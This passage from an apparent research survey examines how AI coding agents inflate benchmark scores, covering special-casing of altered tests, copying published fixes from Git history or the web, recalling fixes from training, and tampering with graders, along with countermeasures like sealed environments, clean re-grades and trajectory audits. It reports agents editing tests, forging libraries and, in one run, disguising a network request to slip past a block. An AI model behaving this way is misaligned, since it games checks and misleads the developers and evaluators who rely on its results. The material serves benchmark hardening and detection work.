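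Ozer and Nti's results suggest that models behave better in an obvious test of character than in a coding task. They also described workplace dilemmas to seven models and asked them to choose between an honest option and a shortcut. Answering as themselves, the models chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 cases. GPT-5.6 never endorsed a shortcut in these dilemmas but cheated in 86% of the coding episodes. Telling the agents that a human auditor would review every file change did not reliably affect how often they cheated. This is some evidence against the idea that a sense of being watched drives the cheating rates, though a model can believe in an auditor without suspecting that the task itself is a trap.

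Thaman's shortcuts are less obvious, and his prompt mentions neither evaluation nor monitoring. Among models that show their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification, usually efficiency. One model reasoned that checking a directory of metadata first would be quicker than scanning the raw logs. This reasoning reads like ordinary problem-solving, but a model can suspect a trap without writing that down.

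### Tendency and prevalence

A cheating rate of 76% means that the agent cheats 76% of the time when it can't pass otherwise. This measures the agent's tendency to cheat, not the prevalence of cheating, which is the share of its passes on ordinary tasks that it gained by cheating. Prevalence also depends on how often the agent needs to cheat and has the means.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 ordinary tasks with visible tests. It solves 80 honestly and cheats successfully on half of the other 20, so 10 of its 90 passes, or 11%, are fake. A stronger agent with the same tendency to cheat might solve 96 honestly and cheat successfully on two of the other four, so 2 of its 98 passes, or about 2%, would be fake. Both agents would have a 50% cheating rate on impossible tasks. If the benchmark hid its tests, as SWE-bench does, neither agent could special-case them, and the prevalence of this kind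 of cheating would be close to zero.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) directly measured the prevalence of unearned passes on two ordinary benchmarks, SWE Atlas TW and Terminal-Bench 2.1. Between 0% and 12.8% of the apparently passed tasks involved a violation, depending on the model and the benchmark. The highest rate was for GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench, with 10 of 78 tasks, but the sample is small, so the true rate could be anywhere between 7% and 22%. The same model cheated in 86% of Ozer and Nti's impossible tasks. The study counted no violations by GPT-6 Astra on either benchmark.

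Impossible tasks can also elicit different kinds of cheating from ordinary ones. *Hodoscope* (2026), a study of automated monitoring, grouped GPT-5's actions by similarity and compared the original SWE-bench tasks with their impossible versions. Groups of actions that edited assertions, special-cased inputs or kept a record of earlier calls appeared only on the impossible tasks. Zhong and colleagues, however, found some of the same cheating on ordinary tasks with visible tests. They had language models review the runs, and most of the flagged runs they inspected by hand contained edited tests or special-casing.

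ImpossibleBench and Thaman's benchmark both measure whether a model is inclined to fake a result, under different degrees of pressure. Thaman describes his own benchmark this way but says ImpossibleBench measures whether a model is capable of faking one. However, a change of prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate on ImpossibleBench from 92% to 1%, and the prompt can't have changed what the model was capable of. Thaman's rates are closer to prevalence because his tasks have honest solutions, but they still depend on which files he left within the model's reach.

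Researchers can still use impossible tasks to compare prompts or scaffolds on the same model, and to collect runs known to contain cheating for testing monitors. The monitors that Zhong and colleagues tried missed many of the SWE-bench cases. Readers can't use results on impossible tasks to work out how many points to subtract from a published score.

### Why a copied fix fails an altered test

If an agent finds the published patch for `parse_duration` in a later commit and submits it, the agent fails, because the patch returns 90 for "1h30m" and the altered test requires 91. Submitting the published patch fails on every SWE-bench task in ImpossibleBench, because Zhong and colleagues kept only alterations that this patch fails. An agent that only copied published patches would therefore have a cheating rate of zero, the same as an agent that did all the work itself.

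A remembered fix fails for the same reason, as does the incomplete fix, which also returns 90. Only two of the six patches can pass, the one that special-cases the altered values and the one that tampers with the grade. If an agent copied the published fix, saw it fail and then special-cased the altered test, the pass would reveal the special-casing but not the copying.

Thaman's rules catch an agent that copies an answer from a leftover file, as o3 did. But his harness generates the tasks and blocks the network, so the agent has no project history to search and no merged fix to download. Researchers who want to observe copying from those sources need real tasks whose published fix the agent can reach, and a record of where the agent looked.

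## Fixes copied from the history or the web, or remembered from training

Every task in SWE-bench has a published fix, because Jimenez and colleagues built the benchmark from pull requests that maintainers had already merged. SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual were built the same way. When an agent starts one of these tasks, the fix has usually been public for months or years.

### Where an agent can find the fix

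Suppose the maintainers merged the reference patch for `parse_duration` in 2021. Cloning the repository with Git normally downloads its whole history. If a benchmark builder then resets the files to the base commit, the agent sees the old code in the project folder, but the later commits stay in Git's storage unless someone deletes them. The pull request, with every changed line, is also on GitHub, and the library's latest release includes the repaired function.

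Agents can also find fixes in copies of the benchmark. Jain describes an agent that found a web page with a copy of SWE-bench, including the hidden tests and the reference patch. Another agent obtained hidden test files and hardcoded the error message the tests checked for.

Sometimes the issue itself contains the fix. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports that several SWE-bench Verified issues describe the reference patch word for word and name the files to change. An agent that follows such an issue breaks no rule, but its success is little evidence that it can find a bug.

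An agent can also work out from its environment that a fix exists. In a Multilingual task from 2019, the agent tried to reproduce a bug in jq, a tool for processing JSON data, using the copy of jq in the container. The container was built after the fix, so the bug didn't appear. According to Jain, the agent inferred that the project had already fixed the bug, which pushed it towards searching for the fix.

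*Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations*, published in 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent finds the answer during the run. Training data contamination is a separate problem, in which the model saw the answer in training. If a project fixed a bug after a model's release, the fix can't be in that model's training data, but an agent with web access can still look it up.

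### How the leak became known

According to NIST, users of SWE-bench Verified discovered in 2025 that agents were searching the Git history and finding later versions of the code. One user opened an issue about "repo state loopholes" on the benchmark's GitHub page. The SWE-bench team removed later commits from its containers and cleaned them further in early 2026, but only people who downloaded the containers again got the fixes. Jain's company, Cursor, was still using copies from before the correction when it ran the study described below.

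SWE-Bench Pro had the same leak. Dan and colleagues cite two user reports of it, from 2025 and 2026. SWE-bench publishes the trajectories of leaderboard entries, so outsiders could later assess how the loophole had affected the rankings. NIST cites this as a reason for other evaluators to publish their trajectories.

CAISI used a language model to search its old logs for cheating, and people checked the successful cases that the model found. The logs covered five models, each of which had attempted 498 Verified tasks once. CAISI had left the internet open so that agents could install software. OpenAI's o3 passed two tasks after reading a newer version of the code it was supposed to repair. In one run, it wrote that it would download the published change for "a lesson". Claude Opus 4 opened some later commits, but never the one that fixed its own task. CAISI reports that 0.1% of runs passed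 this way and calls this a lower bound, since the search may have missed cases.

Removing fixes from the local commit history can lead an agent to look for them elsewhere. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Poolside, a company that trains coding models, describes an agent working on a Django task after Poolside's engineers had cleaned the local history. The agent tried to download the project again from GitHub and search the new copy for commits that mentioned the class it had to repair.

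### The same model in open and sealed environments

A trajectory can show that an agent found the published fix, but not whether the agent needed it. Researchers test this by running the same model on the same tasks in an open environment and in a sealed one, where the container has no later commits and no open network access. Scale AI made an early comparison of this kind with models that could search the web. According to NIST, blocking Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, lowered their performance by about 15%.

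The code-editor company Cursor published the most detailed comparison for coding agents in 2026. The company has an interest in the result because it sells its own model, Composer, in competition with the models it tested, and because it prefers benchmarks built from private code, such as its own CursorBench. But the study was unflattering to Composer, which had the largest gap on SWE-Bench Pro.

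For the sealed runs, Jain's team replaced each project's history with a single commit and restored the original only for grading. They also blocked network access except to a list of package registries, the sites from which programmers install libraries. Separately, they had a language model read all 731 open-environment runs of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting (Opus 4.8 Max) on the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, without telling it which runs had passed. It found that the agent had taken the fix from the web in 57% of the runs and from later commits in 9%. The agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the runs that passed.

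In the sealed environment, the score of Opus 4.8 Max on Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The score of the older Opus 4.6 changed by less than one point. The differences on SWE-bench Multilingual were smaller:

| Model and effort setting | Open | Sealed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
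| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

Composer scores higher than both GPT models and Opus 4.6 in the open environment, and lower than all three in the sealed one. Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by about 15 points in the open environment but by only 6 in the sealed one, so more than half of the apparent progress between the two models depends on the open environment. Opus 4.8's open score exceeds its sealed score by 4 to 5 points at the three lower effort settings and by 8 to 9 at the two highest, perhaps because an agent that works longer has more time to search.

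Jain concludes that newer and more capable models hack far more, but this is truer of Anthropic's models than of OpenAI's. GPT-5.5, for example, has a slightly smaller difference than GPT-5.4.

### How often agents copy, and how much it raises the score

Opus 4.8 Max passed 87.1% of the tasks, and its score fell by 14 points in the sealed environment. If 63% of its passes used a retrieved fix, it passed about 55% of all tasks that way. Its score would have fallen by 55 points, to 32%, if it had failed all of those tasks in the sealed environment.

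The difference arises because an agent can copy a fix that it could have written. Let *k* be the share of all tasks that the agent passes by copying, and *r* the share of those tasks that it would also pass without copying. The amount by which copying raises the score is then

inflation = *k*(1 − *r*).

With *k* = 0.55 and an inflation of 0.14, *r* is about 0.74, so Opus 4.8 Max could apparently have solved about three in four of the tasks on which it copied.

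This calculation assumes that the agent's results on all other tasks stayed the same, which is unlikely, since agents often pass a task in one run and fail it in the next. But the main conclusion doesn't depend on that assumption. The agent had passed 55% of the tasks by copying. Even if it solved all of the other 45% in the sealed environment, it would have needed another 28% to reach 73%, and those could only be tasks on which it had previously copied. So if the auditor's count is right, the agent could solve at least 28 of those 55 percentage points, or just over half, without access to the fixes it had copied.

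Dan and colleagues found a similar proportion while revising SWE-Bench Pro. An unnamed frontier model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, so *r* was about 0.68. The other 114 tasks are 15.6% of the original 731, close to the 14 points that Opus 4.8 Max lost.

This second figure has errors in both directions. Rerunning only the tasks that an agent passed can only lower the number of passes, and some passes turn into failures by chance. But the researchers had blocked only GitHub, so the agent may have found some of the 237 solutions elsewhere. Counting changes both ways better shows the role of chance. In *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a separate repair of the same benchmark that Dan and colleagues cite, blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes.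 If blocking had no effect, the two numbers should be about equal.

A case from the original SWE-bench family shows a smaller effect. IQuest-Coder-V1's claimed score was 81.4%, but in 24.4% of its trajectories it had copied the answer from the commit history. Machine Herald (2026), a news site with AI-written articles, gives a corrected score of 76.2%, about five points lower. If all of those runs had passed and the model could not have solved any of those tasks without copying, the score would have dropped to 57%.

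A company that wants to know whether an agent will look up answers when it should work them out needs the frequency of copying. Comparing two models' programming ability requires the score inflation, for which the frequency is a poor substitute. Composer lost more points than Opus 4.8 Max, but Jain doesn't give the share of Composer's passes that used a retrieved fix. Composer may have copied more often, or it may have been less able to solve the tasks on which it copied.

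In the hundred invented runs on `parse_duration`, 14 agents submitted a copied fix. If about three-quarters of them could have repaired the parser themselves, sealing the environment would lower the score from 80 to about 76 and raise the number of genuine fixes from 50 to about 60.

### What else sealing changes

Sealing an environment also takes away tools that programmers use legitimately. An agent without the web can't read a library's documentation or look up an unfamiliar error message. Cursor's method also removes the project's earlier commits, which often show why code was written the way it was. Some of the 14 points may come from losing this legitimate help. Opus 4.6's score hardly changed under the same restrictions, which is some evidence that the effect is small. But the restrictions would have affected Opus 4.6 less if it rarely used the web for any purpose.

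Other errors make the inflation look smaller than it is. Jain calls his network restrictions a best effort, and they leave the package registries open. In CAISI's logs, o3 used a package manager to install the latest version of a library and read the fixed source code there. An agent in Cursor's sealed environment might be able to do the same. Dan and colleagues prevented this by allowing network access only to the model while the agent works.

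Some of the original Pro tasks have tests that require details the task doesn't state, so a copied fix passes where an independent, correct repair may fail. Tasks of this kind probably account for part of the drop from 87.1% to 73.0%. The 14-point difference is a fair estimate of how much the leaks raised the score, but it may overstate how many bugs the model can't fix.

The auditor's figure of 63% is also somewhat uncertain. An agent might work out a repair and then look up the merged pull request to check it, and the auditor might or might not classify that as retrieval. Jain doesn't report how often people agreed with the auditor's classifications.

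The frequency of copying also varies with the setup. Jain found that agents tried to hack more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping. Dan and colleagues opened the network on their repaired tasks and found that Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own repository in 25. That is far below the 57% that Jain reports for Opus 4.8 Max. The newer model may be less inclined to search, but the repaired tasks also had clearer instructions, which leave an agent with less reason to look for missing details. Agents can still try to get outside code when the network is closed. In one sealed run, Gemini disguised a request for outside code as traffic to the model, and the harness blocked it.

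### Fixes that models remember

Sealing the environment doesn't stop a model from using fixes it remembers from training. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the fixes in SWE-Bench Pro are older than the models they tested, so the score of 99.4% on their revised tasks may include remembered fixes. Opus 4.8 Max may also have remembered fixes for some of the tasks it solved after Cursor closed the network. Some of the copied fixes described as "within reach" may have come from its memory too.

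In February 2026, OpenAI tested whether models remembered tasks in SWE-bench Verified from training. GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach after each reply. Because GPT-5 had been given the reference patch, a separate model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the reference patch or specific wording from the issue for at least some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced Django's new pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers of the change. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted the original developers' comment above the code they removed. OpenAI published its clearest examples but didn't say how common they were. On the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, the same method found fewer and weaker cases, and no model reproduced a complete patch.

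*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) measured memory indirectly, by giving models too little information to solve the task. In one test, a model receives the issue and the project's name, but no code, and has to name a file that the reference patch changes. For the example bug, it would have to guess which file contains `parse_duration`. The best models named a correct file for up to 76% of the tasks in Verified, but for at most 53% of tasks from projects outside SWE-bench.

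In another test, Liang and colleagues give the model the issue and the file, with the functions that the fix changes deleted. The model has to write these functions without knowing their names or parameters. The researchers then split its answer into sequences of five tokens (words, symbols or parts of words) and count how many also occur in the published code. The overlap was up to 35% on SWE-bench tasks and up to 18% on other benchmarks.

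Neither test proves that a model remembers a particular fix. Someone who has worked on Django for years could name the right file from the issue alone. Liang and colleagues therefore rely on the comparison with other projects. Several of these, such as NumPy and PyTorch, are also popular and probably common in training data, so a model that had only read a lot of public code should do about as well on them as on the benchmark's projects. The comparison is imperfect because some projects organise their files more predictably than others.

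*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguished degrees of recall. Human experts revealed each Verified issue to a model piece by piece, without showing it any code, and recorded what it could add from memory. Every model tested showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, including weak forms of recall such as naming an affected file. On more than 18% of the tasks, the models recalled actual lines of the patch or details of the tests.

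### How much memory raises the score

A model that remembers a fix might have been able to work it out anyway, so these percentages don't show how many points memory adds. Measuring that would require testing the same model without the memory, which researchers can only approximate.

Chen and colleagues disguise the repository with a system that rewords the issue, renames the project's files, functions and classes, reorders definitions within files, and rewrites the code near the bug without changing its behaviour. Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. The bug stays in place, and the system translates the agent's work back into the original names for grading. In the example, a model that had memorised the fix to `parse_duration` would encounter the function under an unfamiliar name in an unfamiliar file, though reading the code would still show that it stops after the first number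 and unit.

| Model | Original repositories | Disguised repositories | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

The Gemini result probably overstates the effect on the whole benchmark, because Chen and colleagues selected its 300 tasks for showing the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming had the largest effect of the four changes for every model they tested on each change separately. Rewording the issue made no difference to the two GPT models. Agents also worked much longer in the disguised repositories and spent more than 80% of the extra steps exploring the code. On one Django task, the agent took 217 steps instead of 37 to submit the same patch.

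The disguise may make the code harder to understand, since a name like `LedgerSuite` is misleading for a database class. As a check, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks from after GPT-5.4-mini's release, which the model couldn't have memorised. It solved 17.27% of them both with and without the disguise. This supports their explanation, but 17.27% of 110 is only 19 tasks. If the model's score had fallen in the same proportion as on Verified, it would have solved four or five fewer, and chance could hide a difference that small.

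Even if the disguise is fair, it keeps a model from using its general familiarity with Django as well as its memory of a fix. That familiarity also helps the model with new Django bugs, so a developer who works on Django may learn more from the original score than from the disguised one.

In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) instead remove tasks that a model has probably seen. They first give the model the beginnings of distinctive, repeated pieces of a project's code. If the model completes them correctly more often than it would by chance, they conclude that its training data included the project. They then check whether the published fix was still in the code at the model's training cutoff, when its training data ends. If it was, the model probably saw the repaired version.

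On medium-difficulty tasks in Verified and Multi-SWE-bench, removing the suspected ones lowered the resolve rates of the ten best leaderboard entries by more than 20% in relative terms, which would take a score of 50%, for example, below 40%. The relative drop shrank from 40% for 2023 systems to 5% for 2025 systems, which Wu and colleagues attribute to newer models generalising better.

The remaining tasks may also be harder because they include fixes that the project later removed or rewrote, and developers may rewrite complicated code more often. A model can also have seen a fix without remembering it. The studies therefore agree more on whether the problem exists than on how large it is. The drops of 6 to 14 points that Chen and colleagues found seem a reasonable upper range for the four models they tested, because part of each drop comes from losing legitimate familiarity.

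### Fresh tasks

A benchmark builder can avoid memorised fixes by using bugs that projects fixed after the model's training ended. SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench continuously collect new issues for this purpose. Chen and colleagues checked their disguise on 110 tasks from SWE-rebench's March 2026 set. GPT-5.4-mini solved 17.27% of those tasks and 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified. Memory may not account for all of this roughly 30-point difference, because the new tasks come from other projects and may be harder or have stricter tests.

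A set stays fresh only until developers train new models on data that includes it. Evaluators then have to move to newer tasks, so scores from March and September are not directly comparable. Chen and colleagues also argue that these sets are too small and cover too few types of issue to represent ordinary maintenance work. Continuous collection also leaves people less time to inspect each task.

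Using fresh tasks doesn't stop agents from copying fixes. By the time a task enters the benchmark, its project has already merged the fix, and an agent with web access can find it as easily as an older fix. A benchmark of fresh tasks therefore also needs a sealed environment.

### Private and newly written tasks

CursorBench and the part of SWE-Bench Pro drawn from startups' codebases use private code because it should be absent from both the public web and the training data.

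A private benchmark can still leak during a run. Superconductor, a software company, built one from its own pull requests and found 12 runs, ten by Grok 4.5 and two by Composer 2.5, in which the agent had used GitHub's command-line tool to search for the pull request containing the original solution. Before each run, the company now deletes links to the online repository and all commits after the base commit, but keeps the earlier history.

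The main drawback of private benchmarks is that outsiders can't check the tasks. OpenAI found the faults in SWE-Bench Pro because it could read the public instructions and tests. Private tasks may have just as many faults, and readers have to trust the owner to find them. The owner is harder to trust when it also sells a model that the benchmark ranks, as Cursor does.

A benchmark builder can also write new tasks for which no fix has ever been public, as DeepSWE (2026) does, so that there is no merged pull request or published patch to copy or remember. These tasks can still use existing repositories. RefactorBench, which Liang and colleagues used for comparison, has 100 handwritten tasks in which an agent restructures code in nine open-source Python projects. A model may know these projects well, but it can't have seen the requested change unless a developer happened to make the same one.

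Writing new tasks takes more work than collecting existing ones, because someone has to supply the request, a reference solution and the tests. Written tasks may also be less typical of real maintenance, since they don't come from problems a project's users ran into. Solutions to a new task may also already be public. SpecBench's specifications are new, but they describe programs, such as C compilers, that have had public versions for decades. Once a builder publishes new tasks with their solutions, later models can learn those solutions too. OpenAI recommends protecting the published files with passwords and adding canary strings, which are unusual markers that let developers find the files and remove them from training data.

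## Tampering with the grader, and grading in a clean container

The unfixed `parse_duration` can pass both tests if the agent interferes with the program that runs them. This is hard to prevent because a grader has to run the agent's code to test it. As Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Grades the Agent?*, an agent can therefore keep acting through its code after it has finished its task.

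The risk is greatest when the tests run in the container where the agent worked, because everything it changed there is still in place. SWE-Bench Pro's original harness graded this way, and it restored the test files but not the installed programs. Dan and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a scripted agent that received full marks without editing any source code. It replaced one of the container's programs with a script that reported a pass.

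An agent could tamper with the grade for `parse_duration` in three places:

- In the test files, it could change the expected value from 90 to 60.
- Elsewhere in the container, it could alter the test runner, an installed library or a stored file that the tests use. These changes are outside the project's code, so they don't appear in the patch.
- In the patch, it could add code that changes the reported results during grading, or a fake version of a library the project needs.

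### Restoring the test files

SWE-Bench Pro used to tell agents not to edit the tests. Before running the hidden tests, the revised harness instead restores every file the test patch touches and any test data the agent modified, and deletes agent-written tests that collide with the hidden ones.

A harness that restores too little can fail a legitimate patch. In one task from flipt, every correct solution has to update a sample configuration file, and the hidden test patch edits the same file. The old harness reset test code but deliberately left test data alone. The test patch then failed to apply to the file the agent had edited, so the harness reported a failure without testing the repair. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost 44 runs this way under the old harness and none under the new one.

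Restoring everything would make other legitimate patches fail, because six of the reference patches change test data. Dan and colleagues had to write exceptions for them. They also found runs in which Python tested the old code instead of the agent's repair. The agent had set its changes aside and brought them back, which left outdated compiled files that looked current. The new harness deletes compiled files before grading.

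Agents also change tests when they don't appear to be trying to cheat. Houlamy and colleagues graded 1,374 attempts from two other benchmarks with both the original graders and their own, which always uses the benchmark's tests. The verdicts differed on 18 attempts. In 12 of these, the agent had changed test files to fit its own code or added tests that didn't compile, and the original grader had run the test files as the agent left them.

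### Grading only the patch

Restoring test files does not undo the replacement of a test runner or changes to a library. The harness needs a clean re-grade to exclude everything the agent changed outside its patch. In a clean re-grade, the harness applies only the patch to a fresh container and runs the tests there.

An agent can edit Git's settings to hide changes from the extracted patch. To prevent this, *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ignores the repository's own settings when extracting the patch. It also records warning signs for each attempt, such as altered system packages. The agent-training system described in *Sandman* (2026) leaves test-configuration files out of the patch, because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests. However, an honest repair would fail if it needed a change to such a file.

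A fresh container can also protect honest agents. In their scaffold comparison, Dan and colleagues graded runs in the agent's own container. In 13 of those runs, the agent had rebuilt a component using a different version of Node (the program that runs JavaScript) than the grader used, and the grader crashed. A fresh container would probably have discarded the rebuilt component.

The method suits bug fixes better than other tasks because the result of a bug fix is a set of edited files. Houlamy and colleagues had to leave five tasks out of their comparison because the tests checked something that copying the files doesn't preserve, such as a server the agent had left running.

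### What the clean re-grade caught

Dan and colleagues ran their 642 revised tasks without network access and graded each patch in a clean container. Some agents needed a library that was missing from their own container and that they couldn't download, and in a handful of runs the agent forged it. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so on three tasks by falsifying the records used to verify a library's contents or by editing the shared store of downloaded libraries. Opus 5 and Inkling each made up a version of a library. All these runs passed in the agent's container but failed in the clean one because the patch didn't include the forged files.

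The effect on the scores was small. Three tasks out of 642 are about half a percentage point, so Gemini would have scored roughly 95.4% instead of 94.9%.

It is also unclear whether the agents meant to deceive anyone. A programmer without an internet connection might write a stand-in for a missing library just to get the project to compile, and replace it later. Rejecting the patch in the clean container was right either way, because a maintainer can't use a patch that works only alongside files on the agent's own machine.

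### Forgeries inside the patch

A fresh container doesn't protect against a forgery in the patch. The harness can't separate the forgery from the repair, so it has to apply the whole patch inside the container to test the repair.

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case from Terminal-Bench 3. The task was to prove a theorem in Lean, a language whose checker verifies proofs mechanically. The agent submitted an invalid proof in a file containing a setting that turned off part of the checker. A separate grading environment, which was clean until it applied the agent's patch, rebuilt the project from scratch and awarded full marks.

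SWE-bench has the same weakness, although its harness applies the patch in a fresh container. The harness reads the verdict from the printed log, and the patch's code runs in the process that produces that log. Houlamy and colleagues point out a code comment in which the harness's developers acknowledge that a patch could print lines that look like passing test results.

Dan and colleagues therefore also audit the patches. They look for changes that redirect a library to files the agent supplied, for records of libraries that the original image doesn't contain, and for large new folders that imitate a third-party product. Such an audit finds only what its designers thought to look for. It can also raise false alarms, since some projects legitimately keep copies of other people's libraries in their own repositories.

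Zheng and colleagues examined six isolation measures, each on its own, against seven requirements for a trustworthy score. A separate grading environment removed most of the exposure on four of the seven. None of the measures helped if the grader treated an error as a pass, or if it accepted a result that didn't show the agent had done the task. The first problem occurred in five of Houlamy and colleagues' 18 disagreements, where the tests had crashed and the original grader had still counted them as passed.

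### Judging the results outside the container

Houlamy and colleagues' SplitBench also separates running the tests from judging the results. It copies the agent's files into a fresh container that has no network access and doesn't contain the expected answers. An adapter, a small program in that container, calls the agent's code on the test inputs and returns the outputs. A second program outside the container compares the outputs with the expected values and decides the verdict.

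For the example bug, the adapter would receive "1h30m" and return 60. The program outside would compare that with the correct value, 90, and the patch would fail even if a false report said that every test passed. An object that compares equal to any number, which some agents used on ImpossibleBench, would not help either, because the adapter can return only plain data.

Coding agents converted 180 of the 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE to this format and wrote 429 attacks to check the conversions. The original graders accepted 230 of the attacks, and SplitBench accepted none.

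In a harder trial, Houlamy and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 to obtain a pass without solving the task. It could read all the grading code but not the expected answers. Of 168 completed attempts, 42 passed:

- 33 exploited weak tests in the original task
- 5 relied on answers that were already public
- 3 faked the requested feature
- 1 exploited an error in the conversion.

In one of the three fakes, the task was to make a library reject a certain kind of unsafe input. The agent left the library unchanged and had its own code answer the adapter's calls. The answers were correct, so the program outside had no basis for rejecting them. The approach is limited because a grader that checks only outputs can't detect how the code produced them.

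The protection is also incomplete for regression tests, which check that existing behaviour still works. In 87 of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks, SplitBench accepts the test runner's own report for these tests because converting thousands of them would have cost too much. An agent could therefore hide damage its patch did elsewhere in the project, but it would still have to implement the new feature.

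### Flaws that exist and flaws that agents use

Weaknesses of this kind are widespread. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited ten popular agent benchmarks with BenchJack, an automated tool built to find exploits, and obtained near-perfect scores on nine without solving a single task. This shows that the scores could be faked, but it doesn't show whether the agents on the leaderboards faked theirs.

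Zheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with another Terminal-Bench task, which asked agents to identify which records in a telecom company's data referred to the same customer or entity. The correct answers were on the public web. One agent downloaded them and submitted a reformatted copy, while another wrote a program that worked from the data it had been given. Both passed, but only the first used the flaw in the task. Zheng and colleagues also report that human judges found reward hacking in 69% of the 456 runs they reviewed. Those runs came from a pool of more than 31,000 and include some in which researchers had elicited the exploit, so 69% isn't the rate in ordinary use.

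*The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen team, provides better evidence of what agents do unprompted. An automated reviewer read a Qwen model's runs on training tasks and flagged behaviour that can lead to an unearned pass. One run can appear in several rows of the table.

| Flagged behaviour | Share of runs | Resolve rate of those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
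| Tampering with the harness | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix outside the environment | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a solution file or patch | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| All runs | 100% | 60.0% |

At most 12% of the runs involved either form of tampering, while history searches alone occurred in 21%. Tampering was still more common than the forged dependencies would suggest, and the reviewer flagged interference with the harness slightly more often than looking up an outside fix. A flag does not prove cheating, because an agent may edit a test script just to get it to run.

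Runs with tampering also passed less often than average, while runs in which the agent retrieved a solution passed more often. The Qwen team takes this as a sign that its protections had made tampering less effective. But agents may tamper mostly on tasks they are failing, which would give the tampering runs a low pass rate even if tampering sometimes worked.

On the original SWE-Bench Pro, agents could still reach the published fixes, and copying was far more common. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* counted violations on tasks that several models had passed. Fable 5 had violations on 36 of 49 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 71 of 104. The largest source was access to the reference solution through the Git history. The rates fell to 4 of 36 for Fable 5.1 and 0 of 96 for GPT-6 Astra. The environments may have differed between models, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean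 the newer models are more honest.

These studies used different models, tasks and definitions, so they don't give an exact ratio of copying to tampering. But in all of them, when a solution was available, agents copied it more often than they tampered with the grader. This is expected, since copying takes a command or two and produces a patch that works, while tampering requires the agent to understand the grader. Blocking access to solutions could shift the balance toward tampering, since the agents that forged libraries did so after failing to download the real ones.

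### Which of the six patches a clean re-grade exposes

Re-grading in a clean container can expose only one of the six `parse_duration` patches, the one whose grade was tampered with, and only if the tampering is outside the patch. The last column of the table assumes that the outputs come from a fresh container, as in SplitBench.

| Place of the tampering | Restoring test files | Fresh container | Auditing the patch | Comparing outputs outside |
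|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test files | stops it | no effect if the patch includes the edit | may reveal it | stops it |
| Container, outside the patch | no effect | stops it | no effect | stops it |
| Patch | no effect | no effect | may reveal it | stops false reports, but not faked outputs |

In the hundred invented runs, re-grading in a clean container would therefore remove at most one of the 80 passes. The incomplete, special-cased, copied and remembered fixes would still pass, just as a genuine fix would, because the patch contains everything required to pass.

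## Auditing the record of what the agent did

An agent that copies the published fix for `parse_duration` may submit exactly the same code as an agent that worked alone, but only the copying agent's trajectory contains the command that fetched the fix. In an audit, a person or a language model reads the trajectory and classifies the run according to written rules. For example, the judges that Ludwig and colleagues use decide separately for each kind of shortcut whether the agent used it successfully, attempted it without benefit or never attempted it.

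An audit is also the only way to find failed attempts to cheat. Suppose an agent searches the history for later commits, finds none because the benchmark's builders deleted them, and then repairs the parser itself. Its fix is genuine and passes any test in any container, so only reading the trajectory would reveal the search.

### Held-out tests, file checks and a model judge

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld compared three ways of detecting reward hacking in EvilGenie, a benchmark of 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. Each agent gets ten minutes in a folder with the problem, a solution template, a file of test cases and a script that runs them. It can change any of these files, so it could hardcode the expected answers, have its program read them from the test file, or weaken the script. The researchers used three detectors:

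- Held-out tests flag a program that passes all the visible test cases but fails at least one of up to ten that the agent never saw.
- A file check flags any change to the test cases or the script.
- A language model reads the problem and the final program and looks for cheating.

The researchers then reviewed 27 suspicious submissions by Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the coding agents of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The held-out tests had flagged 14 submissions. Seven of these were reward hacks, and three were heuristics, such as a program that returns a fixed answer for every large input. The other four were legitimate programs that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Three other heuristics, all from Claude Code, passed every test, including the held-out ones.

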